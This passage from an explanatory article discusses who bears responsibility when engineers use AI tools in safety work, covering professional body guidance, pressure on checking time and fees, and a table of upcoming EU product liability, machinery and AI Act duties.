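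Professional bodies mostly apply engineers' existing duty to the new tools. ASCE adopted a policy in 2024 that AI cannot be held accountable or replace an engineer's judgement. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, is more technical. It sets out ten areas of risk and explains how to build a safety argument for a system that contains AI, but it also tells readers to rely on their own skill and judgement. In process safety, *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety*, from the newsletter psmreport, likewise calls the tools helpful but not authoritative.

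The measures above are clearer about who is to blame for a mistake than about how to avoid it. Checking 200 pages may take an engineer weeks, even though accepting responsibility for them takes only a second. Alastair MacGregor of the engineering firm WSP told ASCE that engineers need time to digest solutions a tool has produced, and that firms have to build this time into their work. The same article reports that clients who know about the tools are asking for lower prices and faster delivery. If the fee no longer covers the checking, engineers may sign work they haven't checked.

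In the European Union, several laws add duties for companies:

| Law | Applies from | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker, and software counts as a product |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and change their behaviour as they learn |
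| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Includes AI safety components in the operation of electricity, gas and water supply |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Includes AI safety components in products such as lifts |

The EU postponed the two AI Act dates in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. Once the duties apply, makers of high-risk systems will have to design them for human oversight, and the Act specifically requires that supervisors be able to stay aware of automation bias.

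An AI tool that closes valves in a waterworks could easily fall under these rules. An LLM that drafts the waterworks' hazard analysis probably doesn't, because it isn't a safety component. Much as under IEC 61508, the law leaves checking the LLM's work to the engineer who signs the analysis and the firm that decides how many hours the engineer gets for it.
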